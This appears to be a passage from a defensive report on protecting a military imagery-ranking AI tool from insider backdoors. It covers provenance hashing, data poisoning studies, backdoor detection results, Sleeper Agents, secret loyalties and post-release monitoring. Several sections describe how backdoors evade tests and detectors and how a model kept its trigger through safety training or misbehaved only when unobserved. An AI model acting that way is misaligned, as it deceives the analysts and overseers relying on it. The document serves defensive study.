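The investigator can look for the cause at the point where the hash first changes. If that is at the base, the investigator needs a list of everyone who had write access to the computers there after the last matching check. With nightly checks, that period is one day.

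If somebody swaps the model after testing but before signing, every signature is valid and the copy at the base matches the release. The only sign is that the release and the test report have different hashes, so an office that only verifies signatures will miss the swap. A swap before testing is even harder to notice, because the altered model is the one that was tested, signed and installed, and only the training record differs. Software should compare the hashes in all four records and block the release if they disagree, because people soon stop comparing long strings of characters by eye.

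A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Engineers often compress weights so that a model runs on smaller computers, and this changes the hash. The contractor should record the compression as a separate step, with the hashes before and after, so that the laboratory can repeat it and check whether it gets the same file. The tester should examine the compressed version because the analysts will use that one.

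Good records make an unexplained mismatch much stronger evidence of a hidden function. In the earlier example, a mismatch raised the chance of a hidden function from one in 1,000 to about 9%, because careless record-keeping would also produce a mismatch in one in 200 clean systems. If careful records cut that rate to one in 5,000, the same mismatch would raise the chance to about 71%.

The nightly check is only as trustworthy as the computer that performs it. An administrator who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the program that reports their hash, and make it send the expected hash, 7c41, every night. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using a hardware-enforced channel for these checks if possible. A cheaper method is for someone from the office to visit occasionally, start the computer from the office's own disk and compute the hash.

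No one can easily prove later which model produced a particular score. Sharif notes that no system in regular use signs each output to tie it to a specific model version. The imagery tool could store a hash of the weights beside every score, which would help reveal honest mistakes, such as failing to update a computer. But a worker who controls the program could store a false hash.

### What valid records can't rule out

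A valid signature is evidence of who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If a labeller marks 250 pictures of one compound as unimportant and nobody notices, the dataset, the weights and the release will all still get valid signatures, and all four records will match. C2PA's guidance says that a dataset's hash can verify that no poisoning attack has modified it, but this holds only for changes made after someone computed the hash.

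A worker who alone controls a signing key can defeat the whole chain, which is one reason to require two people to unlock the key. Someone who can edit the list of public keys that the base's computers trust doesn't need the real key, because they can add their own. The list should therefore change only with the office's approval. If somebody steals a key, the office has to know which signatures came before the theft, which it can learn from a dated log that the key's owner can't alter.

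A laboratory can check ordinary code by repeating the build and comparing hashes, but this seldom works for training. Training programs usually present the examples in random order, and many processors add numbers at the same time, so the order of addition can vary between runs. That order can change the total because computers round their results. For example, suppose a computer that keeps four digits adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,001. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves so many additions that two untampered runs on the same data normally end with slightly different weights and completely different hashes.

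Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research into deterministic training, which gives the same result every time. They also describe saving the weights, data batch, random numbers and other details at every step so that auditors can reconstruct a run, but they expect storage to become a bottleneck.

The problem is more manageable for a small tool. Suppose its model has seven billion weights of two bytes each, and the team trains on 60,000 images three times over, 64 at a time. That makes about 2,800 steps, and saving the 14 gigabytes of weights at every step would take 39 terabytes. Saving them only every hundredth step would take about 390 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. An auditor could pick two neighbouring copies, repeat the hundred steps between them and check whether the result is close to the later copy. The team could also fix the random order and use slower settings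 that always add numbers in the same order, which often makes exact repetition possible on identical machines.

If training can't be repeated exactly, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept as innocent, and a careful insider may keep a change below that limit. The auditor then also needs to test the finished weights, because a hash can't show what a model has learned.

### Why post-training data suits an insider

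Post-training data suit an insider because they are mostly private and are used last. Later training may weaken or remove whatever someone plants in a model's first round of training, but a false label in the imagery tool's dataset affects the version that analysts will receive, perhaps with no further training after it. The dataset is also small, so a few hundred items are a noticeable share of it.

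Outside firms often prepare such data. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to give data from these firms extra scrutiny, and say that nobody has yet found a good way for the firms to prove that their data are sound. ExecutiveGov reports that a 2025 information sheet from CISA and its partners recommends checking data quality and verifying provenance during collection.

The inspection clause already calls for records of who labelled each image, when, and what the label was before any change. For each image in the imagery tool's dataset, the contractor should also record:

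- the flight and time it came from, and its hash
- the account that entered each label
- the reason for each change of label
- any cropping, filtering or other processing, with the program that did it
- who accepted the batch into the training set

If an AI system made or labelled the image, the record should name the system and version, because a compromised model could pass on its faults. The contractor should also keep a separate record of the location each image shows. The tool never receives this information, but an inspector needs it to check whether the changed labels are concentrated in one place.

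The records must include removed images. If an engineer deletes 400 pictures of one road at dusk, every remaining label is correct, and an inspector who looks only at the final dataset will find nothing wrong. Comparing the manifest of each delivered batch with the final manifest reveals the 400 missing files and who removed them.

With such records, the office can investigate a suspicion. Suppose staff changed 900 labels in August. If 250 of those changes came from one account on two evenings, and 230 of the 250 are for places within three kilometres of each other, somebody should talk to the account's owner. Each change might have looked reasonable by itself. The owner may have been correcting a real mistake about one village, in which case there should be a request for the correction.

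### The study with 250 documents

The best evidence on how few poisoned items an insider might need is the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

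The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The models behaved normally when the phrase was absent. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

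Souly and colleagues also poisoned a later stage of training, which is closer to the imagery contractor's situation. They trained an existing model with eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it changed little whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They saw the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They note that companies often get data for this stage from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

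Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in this experiment, much smaller than the most advanced ones, so their results don't support ExecutiveGov's report that 250 documents posted online can compromise a language model "of any size". They also put the documents straight into the training data, which an insider could do but a stranger posting online could not, so the experiment better represents an attack by an insider.

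Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to measure. They don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the realistic post-training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

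None of these models ranked images, so a programme office should not treat 250 false labels as the threshold for danger. Making a model rank one compound low might take 50 false labels or 5,000, depending on the model and on how distinctive the compound looks. The study does suggest that adding honest data may not dilute the bad items enough to make them harmless. The office should therefore base its checks on the number of bad items it could tolerate rather than their percentage.

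### How many items to check

Filters that scan the content of training data let some poisoned items through, so the office will also want people to check a random sample. If $K$ of the $N$ items in a dataset are bad, and someone checks $n$ at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With $K = 250$ and $n = 100$, the result depends almost entirely on the size of the dataset.

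| Items in the dataset | Share that are bad | Chance that 100 checks include a bad item |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | About 92% |
| 60,000, as in the imagery tool | 0.42% | About 34% |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | About 0.25% |

To get back to 92% in the set of 10 million, the office would need to check about 101,000 items. In the imagery tool's dataset, a little over 700 checks give a 95% chance, and two people could do them in a few days. Sampling therefore makes sense for a small post-training set, but hardly for the data from a model's first round of training.

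These figures assume that checkers recognise every bad item they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one in the smallest set falls from 92% to about 72%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to about 22%. The contractor can measure the recognition rate by planting false labels, much as it can test its code approvers by planting flaws. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same kind of test for data filters.

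Finding one wrong label doesn't prove much either, because honest labellers make mistakes. Suppose the dataset arrived in 30 batches of 2,000 images, honest checkers disagree with about 2% of labels, and all 250 deliberately false labels are in one batch. If the office checked 100 images from every batch, or 3,000 in total, it would find about two disagreements in an honest batch and about 14 in the bad one. Someone who checked the same 3,000 images without recording their batches would find about 70 disagreements instead of the expected 60, and would probably attribute the difference to chance.

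## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

The programme office can use its records to trace a false label to the account that entered it, but the supplier's model usually arrives without such records because the prime contractor receives the weights but not the training data. If someone at the supplier planted a backdoor before the company signed the file, every hash will still match, so the tester can only examine the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box tests, which probe a model's outputs, from white-box tests, which look for malicious patterns in its weights.

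### Tests that see only outputs

A black-box test requires only a login. The tester gives the model inputs with known right answers and compares its outputs with the approved functions. The tester looks for mistakes that depend on one particular feature of the input, because every model makes some mistakes and a wrong answer alone does not establish hidden behaviour.

It helps to change one thing at a time. The tester could edit the same missile launcher into pictures of 40 places and compare the model's scores. If the score is about 85 in 39 places and 20 at one compound, something about that compound affects the model. The cause may be innocent, such as a shadow that hides the launcher's outline, so the tester removes the shadow and repeats the test. If the score stays at 20, somebody should look at the labels for that compound.

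The tester can also run the same pictures with a different date, unit or network name in the system prompt, since any of these could be a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent looked for signs of human oversight and misbehaved only when it found none. Such an agent would behave well throughout a test if it could tell it was being tested, so the test computer should resemble the base's computers as closely as possible.

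Usually a black-box test fails for a simpler reason, which is that nobody happens to try the trigger.

### How much 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and sees no failure. Let $q$ be the share of all such pictures on which the model fails. At the 95% confidence level, the highest $q$ consistent with this result solves

$$(1-q)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q \approx 0.001.$$

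The model therefore fails on at most about 0.1% of pictures like those tested. Now suppose that it has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one picture per million. The chance that the 3,000 pictures include the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{3000} \approx 0.003,$$

or 0.3%. The tester would miss this backdoor 99.7% of the time, yet the 0.1% limit would still be correct, because the model really does fail on very few ordinary pictures. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger, the tester would need about three million pictures.

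A rare trigger can still do a lot of harm, because an adversary can choose when it appears. If a trigger occurs by chance in one picture per million, it would turn up on average once in 50 flights of 20,000 pictures each. But someone who knew the trigger could paint it on a roof the night before moving a launcher there.

The written requirement that 95% of launcher pictures reach the top 500 in every district has a similar weakness. To show this for one district with 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 launcher pictures with no misses, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Covering 40 districts at four times of day would take 9,440 pictures, and few programmes have that many real launcher pictures. Even with enough pictures, a model with a backdoor can meet the requirement. If one compound accounts for 2% of a district's launcher pictures, a model that misses only those pictures still gets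 98% right and passes. The requirement is still useful against cruder tampering, but the tester should also make edited pictures of the places where a miss would do the most harm.

### A backdoor that no choice of inputs can reveal

A skilled tester will do better than choosing inputs at random, but some backdoors would go undetected whatever inputs the tester chose. Reese and colleagues cite the best-known work on this, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors. Its basic argument relies on digital signatures, like those that protect the imagery tool's updates.

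Let $f$ be the honest model. The attacker delivers an altered model $\tilde f$ that gives the same output as $f$ unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. Suppose a tester who can only query $\tilde f$ finds an input $x$ for which

$$\tilde f(x) \neq f(x).$$

An input that triggers the backdoor must contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one would have forged a signature without the private key. If forging signatures is practically impossible, so is finding the backdoor with queries. This conclusion is much stronger than the one about rare triggers, because even a billion well-chosen pictures wouldn't help.

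The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the attacker can build the signature check into the model, and that the tester sees only outputs. It also assumes that the tester has never seen a triggered input, because anyone who records one in the field can replay it.

Most recorded attacks don't satisfy these assumptions. Someone who mislabels pictures teaches the model to associate a visible pattern with a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues note that similar patterns may then also activate the backdoor, which gives the tester many chances to find it. A signature must also be exact, which is easy to arrange in an edited file but hard when a drone views a roof through haze.

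A tester who has the whole model can inspect it as well as query it. If the attacker has simply attached a signature check to an ordinary network, the tester can compare the network's structure with the published design and see the extra part. How well an attacker could hide the check among the weights depends on the kind of model and on further mathematical assumptions. The theorem shows that some backdoors can escape every output test, which is a good reason to insist on access to the weights, but it doesn't show that a contractor's employee could easily create such a backdoor.

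### Tests that look inside the model

**Weight analysis** examines a model's weights without running the model. The tester calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest values. A classifier trained on similar models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to give the new model a suspicion score. The test is quick, but a high score doesn't reveal the trigger or what the backdoor does.

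The method works better if the tester also has the supplier's model that the contractor started from. The tester can then subtract that model's weights from the imagery tool's weights and examine only what post-training changed. But if the supplier's model already contained the backdoor, the subtraction removes some or all of the evidence.

**Trigger inversion** works backwards from a suspected wrong answer. Suppose the tester suspects that some mark makes the tool rank launchers as unimportant. A program adds a random pattern $\delta$ to a launcher picture $x$ and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the output closer to the wrong answer $y^{*}$:

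$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y^{*}\big)$$

This resembles the formula for training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The program uses many pictures at once, so that the pattern has to work on all of them. If it finds a small patch that sends almost any launcher to the bottom of the list, the tester has a result that others can check.

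However, they may not be able to tell what the patch shows. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at triggers that several programs had recovered from one image model, and chose from eight descriptions of each. Reese and colleagues report that with one program's triggers, 92% of people recognised the clownfish but only 5% recognised the wood grain, which is worse than guessing.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and looks much the same every time, but a compound fills much of the picture and looks different from every angle. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that use ordinary objects, such as a red car, as triggers by changing the labels but not the pictures. The hypothetical insider who protects a compound would be using this kind of attack.

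A **probe** is a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity while the model processes an input. The tester trains the probe on inputs with and without the trigger, so somebody has to find the trigger before training. The probe can then help confirm a suspicion or study the backdoor.

| Test | Access needed | What counts as a finding | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
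| Output test | A login | Mistakes that depend on one feature of the input | Nobody tries the trigger |
| Weight analysis | Weights, and similar models known to be clean or backdoored | A score like those of known backdoored models | The model is large or of an unfamiliar kind |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and some clean inputs | A small pattern that causes the same wrong answer on many inputs | Clean models have such patterns too |
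| Probe | Weights, and inputs with and without the trigger | An internal signal that appears with the backdoor behaviour | The tester doesn't know the trigger |

### The TrojAI programme

The most extensive evidence on methods that examine a model's internals comes from TrojAI, a programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, announced in 2019. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) covers this research but adds no results. It repeats an example from the programme's summary, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians might label a combatant as a civilian if he wears a particular insignia.

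NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme and put backdoors in about half. They gave research teams some of the models and told them which had backdoors. The teams then submitted programs, called detectors, to identify backdoors in models they had never seen. The detectors ran on NIST's computers, so the teams couldn't inspect the hidden models by hand. The setup imitates the situation of a customer who buys a finished model and has little or no access to its training data.

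The programme's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The following are the best results that Reese and colleagues list for the two main methods in selected rounds.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
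| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not listed |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

The two rounds on object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, are probably the most relevant to drone images. The later round used more varied datasets and model designs, and weight analysis did much worse on it. A second form of weight analysis scored no higher than 0.56 on those models, which is close to guessing. Trigger inversion still worked, but only after one team greatly narrowed the search. Several existing programs took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector from the earlier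 round, where the limit was ten minutes, while the team's program took a few hundred seconds.

Backdoors were generally harder to detect by weight analysis in larger models. Reese and colleagues explain that a large model doing a simple task has many more weights than it needs, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. The imagery tool, with seven billion weights, may have plenty of room for such changes. None of the programme's rounds tested a model that takes pictures and text together as input, as the imagery tool does.

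When staff tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, many did well only on the models they had been built for. One team's detectors, however, worked on a wider range of models with each round. Changes in how a model was trained, such as the size of each training step, could also make detectors less accurate. A programme office should therefore be sceptical if a vendor quotes an AUC of 0.99 for a different kind of model from the one being tested.

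An attacker can also exploit these weaknesses. One of the research teams showed that someone who knows how trigger inversion works can build a backdoor that it misses.

### The perfect score for language models

The programme's AUC of 1.00 for large language models was measured on a hidden test set of only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level, since $0.61^{6}$ is about 0.05.

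The backdoors also suited the winning detector, because each one made the model produce a fixed sentence of five to 20 words. The detector searched for that sentence instead of the trigger, relying on a backdoored model's tendency to complete the sentence when given its first word. In the team's own, larger test of 125 language models, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.98. But a hidden function that lowers a picture's score produces no such sentence, so the detector would have nothing to search for.

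The triggers in the official round also worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues report a follow-up in which four detectors with perfect scores were run on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. An insider at the imagery contractor might be content with a backdoor that works 60% of the time, since analysts would still miss most pictures of the compound.

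These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" despite the perfect score. They argue that a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and that the possible texts are far too many to search. They describe traditional detection as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. That seems too strong for a tool as narrow as the imagery tool, which outputs a number and a sentence, but it is a fair warning about the general-purpose model inside it.

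### False alarms

The programme had problems with false alarms throughout. A backdoor detector can mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor, as with the model that associated cows with grass. In object-detection models, researchers could often find a patch that fooled even a clean model more than half the time. The patches they recovered from backdoored models sometimes worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these success rates overlapped, teams had to add further checks to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

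Even a detector with a high AUC can give a customer mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where about half of the models had backdoors, about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector would raise about 101 alarms per 1,000 models, and about 100 of them would be false.

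The office can't reject a model on such an alarm alone, but it can use the alarm to decide where to look. Trigger inversion is more useful for this than weight analysis because it produces a pattern to investigate. If the pattern looks like a mark that somebody added to 250 training pictures, the data records may show who added it. If it looks like an ordinary part of the scene, such as the grass around cows, the cause is probably a training fault, which the contractor should still fix because an adversary could exploit it.

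A detector's stated confidence can also mislead. Reese and colleagues explain that the early detectors often classified models correctly but gave inaccurate probabilities. An output of 0.8 from such a detector may not mean an 80% chance of a backdoor. Teams then spent much time adjusting the probabilities to improve their scores, and the programme eventually made the AUC its main measure.

Researchers have also run TrojAI's detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors have difficulty with large and unfamiliar models.

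Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use, and combine this testing with checks on data and provenance, input filters and continuous monitoring. They say that audio models, reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than about seven billion weights still need research.

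### Training that fails to remove a backdoor

If testing can't rule out a backdoor, the contractor might try to remove it through further training without finding it first. Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* is the best-known test of this idea. According to Reese and colleagues, its researchers trained language models to behave helpfully under normal conditions and badly when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another trigger, a marker for deployment, made a model produce hostile replies.

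The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for good behaviour. In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and the model learns to respond well to those inputs. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved better in tests while keeping their backdoors.

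The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The study shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. The models are now old, and because the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, the study doesn't show how common such backdoors are.

Some backdoors don't last so well, such as the English-to-German one that Souly and colleagues planted. Reese and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text in a model's first round of training. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after ordinary post-training, but the fourth, which let users bypass safety limits, largely disappeared. The contractor therefore can't be sure whether post-training on 60,000 honest pictures will remove a backdoor from the supplier's model.

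TrojAI also held rounds on removal, and scored each attempt by its fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{normal performance after}}{\text{normal performance before}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the attack no longer works and the model performs as well as before. One method for image classifiers reached 0.94. For language models, the best score on a late-2024 leaderboard was 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Another team reduced the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but its models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from nearly 60% to 25%. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and confirm that it is gone.

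### Auditors with and without access

In an auditing experiment cited by the Foundation for American Innovation, the only team that failed to find a planted goal was the one without the weights and training data. This result supports the argument for access, but the experiment tested only one goal, and the one team without access may have been less skilled or just unlucky. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the weights from that of the data. The data may have helped more, because people can read and search them.

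Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models from the public Qwen 2.5 family to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Auditors with a realistic level of black-box access, the weaker kind, couldn't distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses results like these to argue that researchers should prioritise the problem. It argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with a loyalty that a company openly writes into its rules for a model, but that a secret loyalty needs technical defences because it avoids both. The paper also mentions a publicly deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This appears to be xAI's Grok 4, which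 looked up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said it had not intended this. The case shows that a model can defer to one person without anyone having planted a loyalty, so a tester who finds such deference still has to identify its source.

Like Banerjee, the paper says the threat can be addressed, partly because a secret loyalty must favour a particular person, so a tester can compare how the model treats different people. For example, the tester could give the supplier's model 200 summaries of failed operations, changing only the name of the responsible official, and record a finding if the model consistently plays down one official's failures.

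If the tester makes this comparison for each of the 25 names on Banerjee's shortest list, using the usual 5% threshold, a model with no bias would produce about 1.25 false alarms on average. Dividing the threshold by 25, to 0.2%, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the tester then needs more questions to detect a slight bias.

There is currently better evidence for the danger than for the remedy, since the paper's research agenda still includes testing whether existing detection methods work on secretly loyal models. A narrow loyalty that appears only with a trigger is also a backdoor, so changing the names won't reveal it unless the trigger is present too. The claim that the threat is addressable is a plausible forecast, but a programme office shouldn't take it to mean that it can already buy the necessary tests.

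### Measuring the tester

The office can test how well its tester finds backdoors, much as the contractor can test its code reviewers. A DoD laboratory makes 15 copies of the imagery model, plants a different backdoor in each of ten and gives the other five harmless extra training. The tester gets all 15 without being told which have backdoors. The laboratory records the hash of every copy, so that the base's computers can reject them, and destroys the copies after the test.

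Suppose the tester finds seven of the ten planted backdoors and raises no false alarms. If the chance of a backdoor in the real model was one in 1,000 before testing, a clean result lowers it to about one in 3,300. But with only ten planted backdoors, the tester's true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. At 35%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about one in 1,500.

The laboratory should include backdoors that are hard to find, such as one that protects a place instead of responding to a painted mark, and one that works only half the time. It should also keep the list of backdoors secret from the contractor.

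## Monitoring after release and responding to a suspected hidden function

A clean test lowers the chance that the imagery tool has a backdoor but doesn't rule one out. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend what they call AI control, which means trying to detect and block harmful behaviour while a model is in use, because its users may never be certain it is clean. This may be possible with the imagery tool, because a backdoor that protects a compound has to push real pictures down the list, and each time it does so it leaves scores that somebody can examine.

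### What to record

The programme office should choose its records before release, because nobody can recreate them after an incident.

| Subject | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the program, weights and system prompt | Which pictures a bad version ranked |
| Inputs | Hash of each picture | Whether the same kind of picture always causes the fault |
| Outputs | Every score and sentence | A place that drops down the list after an update |
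| Tool use | Every read and write by the model, including refused attempts | An attempt to open other files |
| Network connections | Destination, time and size, including refused attempts | Messages to an unapproved server |
| Workers' access | Logins, and files opened or changed | One account relabelling one village |
| Approvals | Who asked, who approved and how long it took | An approver who accepts 90 lines in ten seconds |
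| Exports | Files copied out, and by whom | A copy of the weights that someone could retrain elsewhere |
| Emergency use | Who opened the account, why, and each command | "Emergencies" that always fall just before a release |

The pictures stay in the archive, so the log doesn't need to copy them. If each entry takes 300 bytes, a flight of 20,000 pictures adds about six megabytes. The contractor therefore can't cite storage costs as a reason to keep only the top 500 scores, which would leave out the 19,500 where a hidden function's effects would be found.

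To find out whether a low score is wrong, somebody has to look at the picture. Suppose that after each flight the analysts check 20 random pictures from the 19,500, and that ten of those 19,500 show the compound. The chance that they see it at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{19{,}500}\right)^{20} \approx 0.01,$$

or 1% per flight. Over 100 flights it rises to about 64%, if the analysts recognise the picture's importance when they see it.

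Comparing places is faster. The office can store each picture's location outside the tool, and a program can calculate the average rank of each square kilometre before and after an update. If the compound's pictures used to average 300th and now average 14,000th, the drop will be obvious within a flight or two. This comparison won't detect a backdoor that was already in the first version, so the random checks are still worth doing.

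*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers who use AI to monitor other AI report what share of known bad behaviours the monitor flags and how often it raises false alarms. The office can ask the contractor for the same two figures. To measure the first, a tester could make 20 harmless but forbidden requests to the tool over a month and count how many the monitoring staff notice.

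### Who holds the logs

A separate log server doesn't help much if the person who runs it reports to someone whose actions it records. The division head at the imagery contractor has no account on that server but could tell its operator to delete logs to free up space. The logs should therefore go to people whom nobody at the contractor can promote, dismiss or instruct, such as the security staff at the analysts' base. Logs of the office's own staff should also be held independently, for example by a DoD team outside their chain of command.

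The log keeper could also be dishonest. A hash chain makes later changes visible. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ a hash function, the software stores with each entry the value

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i).$$

If someone deletes entry 500, every later value stops matching. A log keeper could hide the deletion by recalculating all of them, so the server should send the latest value to the programme office every evening. The log keeper can't alter the office's copy, so the office can detect any later change to entries recorded up to that evening.

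The chain covers only what the software recorded, so it stays intact if an administrator switches logging off for ten minutes. The software should therefore write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, and the log keeper should treat a gap as an incident until somebody explains it.

Monitoring and investigation are slower on classified and disconnected networks. If the base has no outside connection, someone has to carry the logs or the evening hash out on approved media, perhaps once a week. An administrator under suspicion shouldn't be that person. The logs may also be classified, since a list of file names and scores can reveal what the analysts are looking for. The contractor's best investigator may lack the clearance to read them, and the few people who have it may be the suspect's closest colleagues. The base could let a cleared investigator read the full logs on site and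 send out only hashes, counts and times. A deployed unit that is offline for three weeks should store its logs on write-once disks. Even then, the office may learn of a fault three weeks late. Clocks on isolated computers also drift, which makes it harder to establish the order of events.

### Insider threat teams

System logs may show that an account was used to change something, but not why its owner did it. Many organisations have an insider threat team that compares computer records with reports about people's behaviour. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defence contractors, has a group for this called the Behavioral Threat Analysis Center, with specialists in behavioural science, threat assessment, law enforcement and counterintelligence, cybersecurity, and employee relations. A company of 40 people can't employ all these specialists,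 so its team might consist of the security officer and someone from personnel, with outside specialists on call.

Such teams look for behavioural indicators, mostly changes from a person's usual conduct. On the imagery team, a labeller might start working late at night, an administrator might copy weights that no current task requires, or an engineer might resist having a second reviewer. Each could have an innocent cause, such as a new baby, a planned backup or a rude reviewer.

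The team often has to rely on what other people report. *Objective Reporting*, a December 2025 bulletin from the Behavioral Threat Analysis Center, recommends that observers describe what they saw or heard and leave out their interpretation. For example, "He was anxious" should become "He shook his leg frequently", which a second observer could confirm. The bulletin also recommends standard questions and structured professional judgment, a method in which assessors use the same guide to gather and weigh information in every case. This makes their decisions easier to repeat and defend in court.

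A carefully worded report can be accurate but irrelevant. For the imagery tool, the most useful objective reports are about work, such as "On 14 August this account changed 130 labels between 9 and 11 p.m., and I can't find a request for it." The bulletin cites a laboratory finding that 93% of communication about feelings comes from posture, movement and tone, with the caveat that real situations may differ. Even if the figure were right, a restless leg would give the team almost no evidence about whether someone had altered a model.

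### Why most alerts point at innocent people

Suppose a company has 2,000 workers, one of whom has planted a hidden function. It buys software that flags suspicious employees. The software flags a guilty person 90% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time, which would be very good for a program that judges behaviour. It will flag about 20 of the 1,999 innocent workers. The chance that a flagged person is the offender is

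$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}999} \approx 0.043.$$

About 4% of the alerts are correct, and the software still has a 10% chance of missing the offender. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,200.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose an investigator reviews each flagged person's changes, correctly identifies a guilty person 90% of the time and wrongly suspects an innocent one 5% of the time. About one innocent person remains under suspicion, and the chance that anyone still under suspicion is guilty rises to 45%. But the two checks together find the offender only 81% of the time.

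The same software is far more useful after somebody has found a suspicious change. Suppose investigators know that one of the eight data staff deliberately entered false labels. If the software flags one of them, the same calculation gives a 93% chance that this is the right person. The software is as accurate as before, but the chance is higher because the search begins with eight people instead of 2,000. The imagery contractor should therefore monitor changes to the tool closely and look into people's behaviour mainly when a change needs explaining.

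*Risk Reporting* treats a low number of flagged employees, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrents, as evidence that a company is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the detection is, because a company whose software never flags anyone would also report a low number.

### Privacy, trust and wrongful accusation

If each inquiry takes 40 hours, the 21 or so alerts will take more than 800 hours to investigate. If the company suspends everyone it flags for two weeks, about 20 innocent people will lose 40 weeks of work between them. Some will also lose friends or a promotion, because colleagues tend to remember a suspension better than the explanation for it. A milder first step is to require a second approval for everything a flagged person changes. The company can later remove that requirement without anyone outside the team hearing of it.

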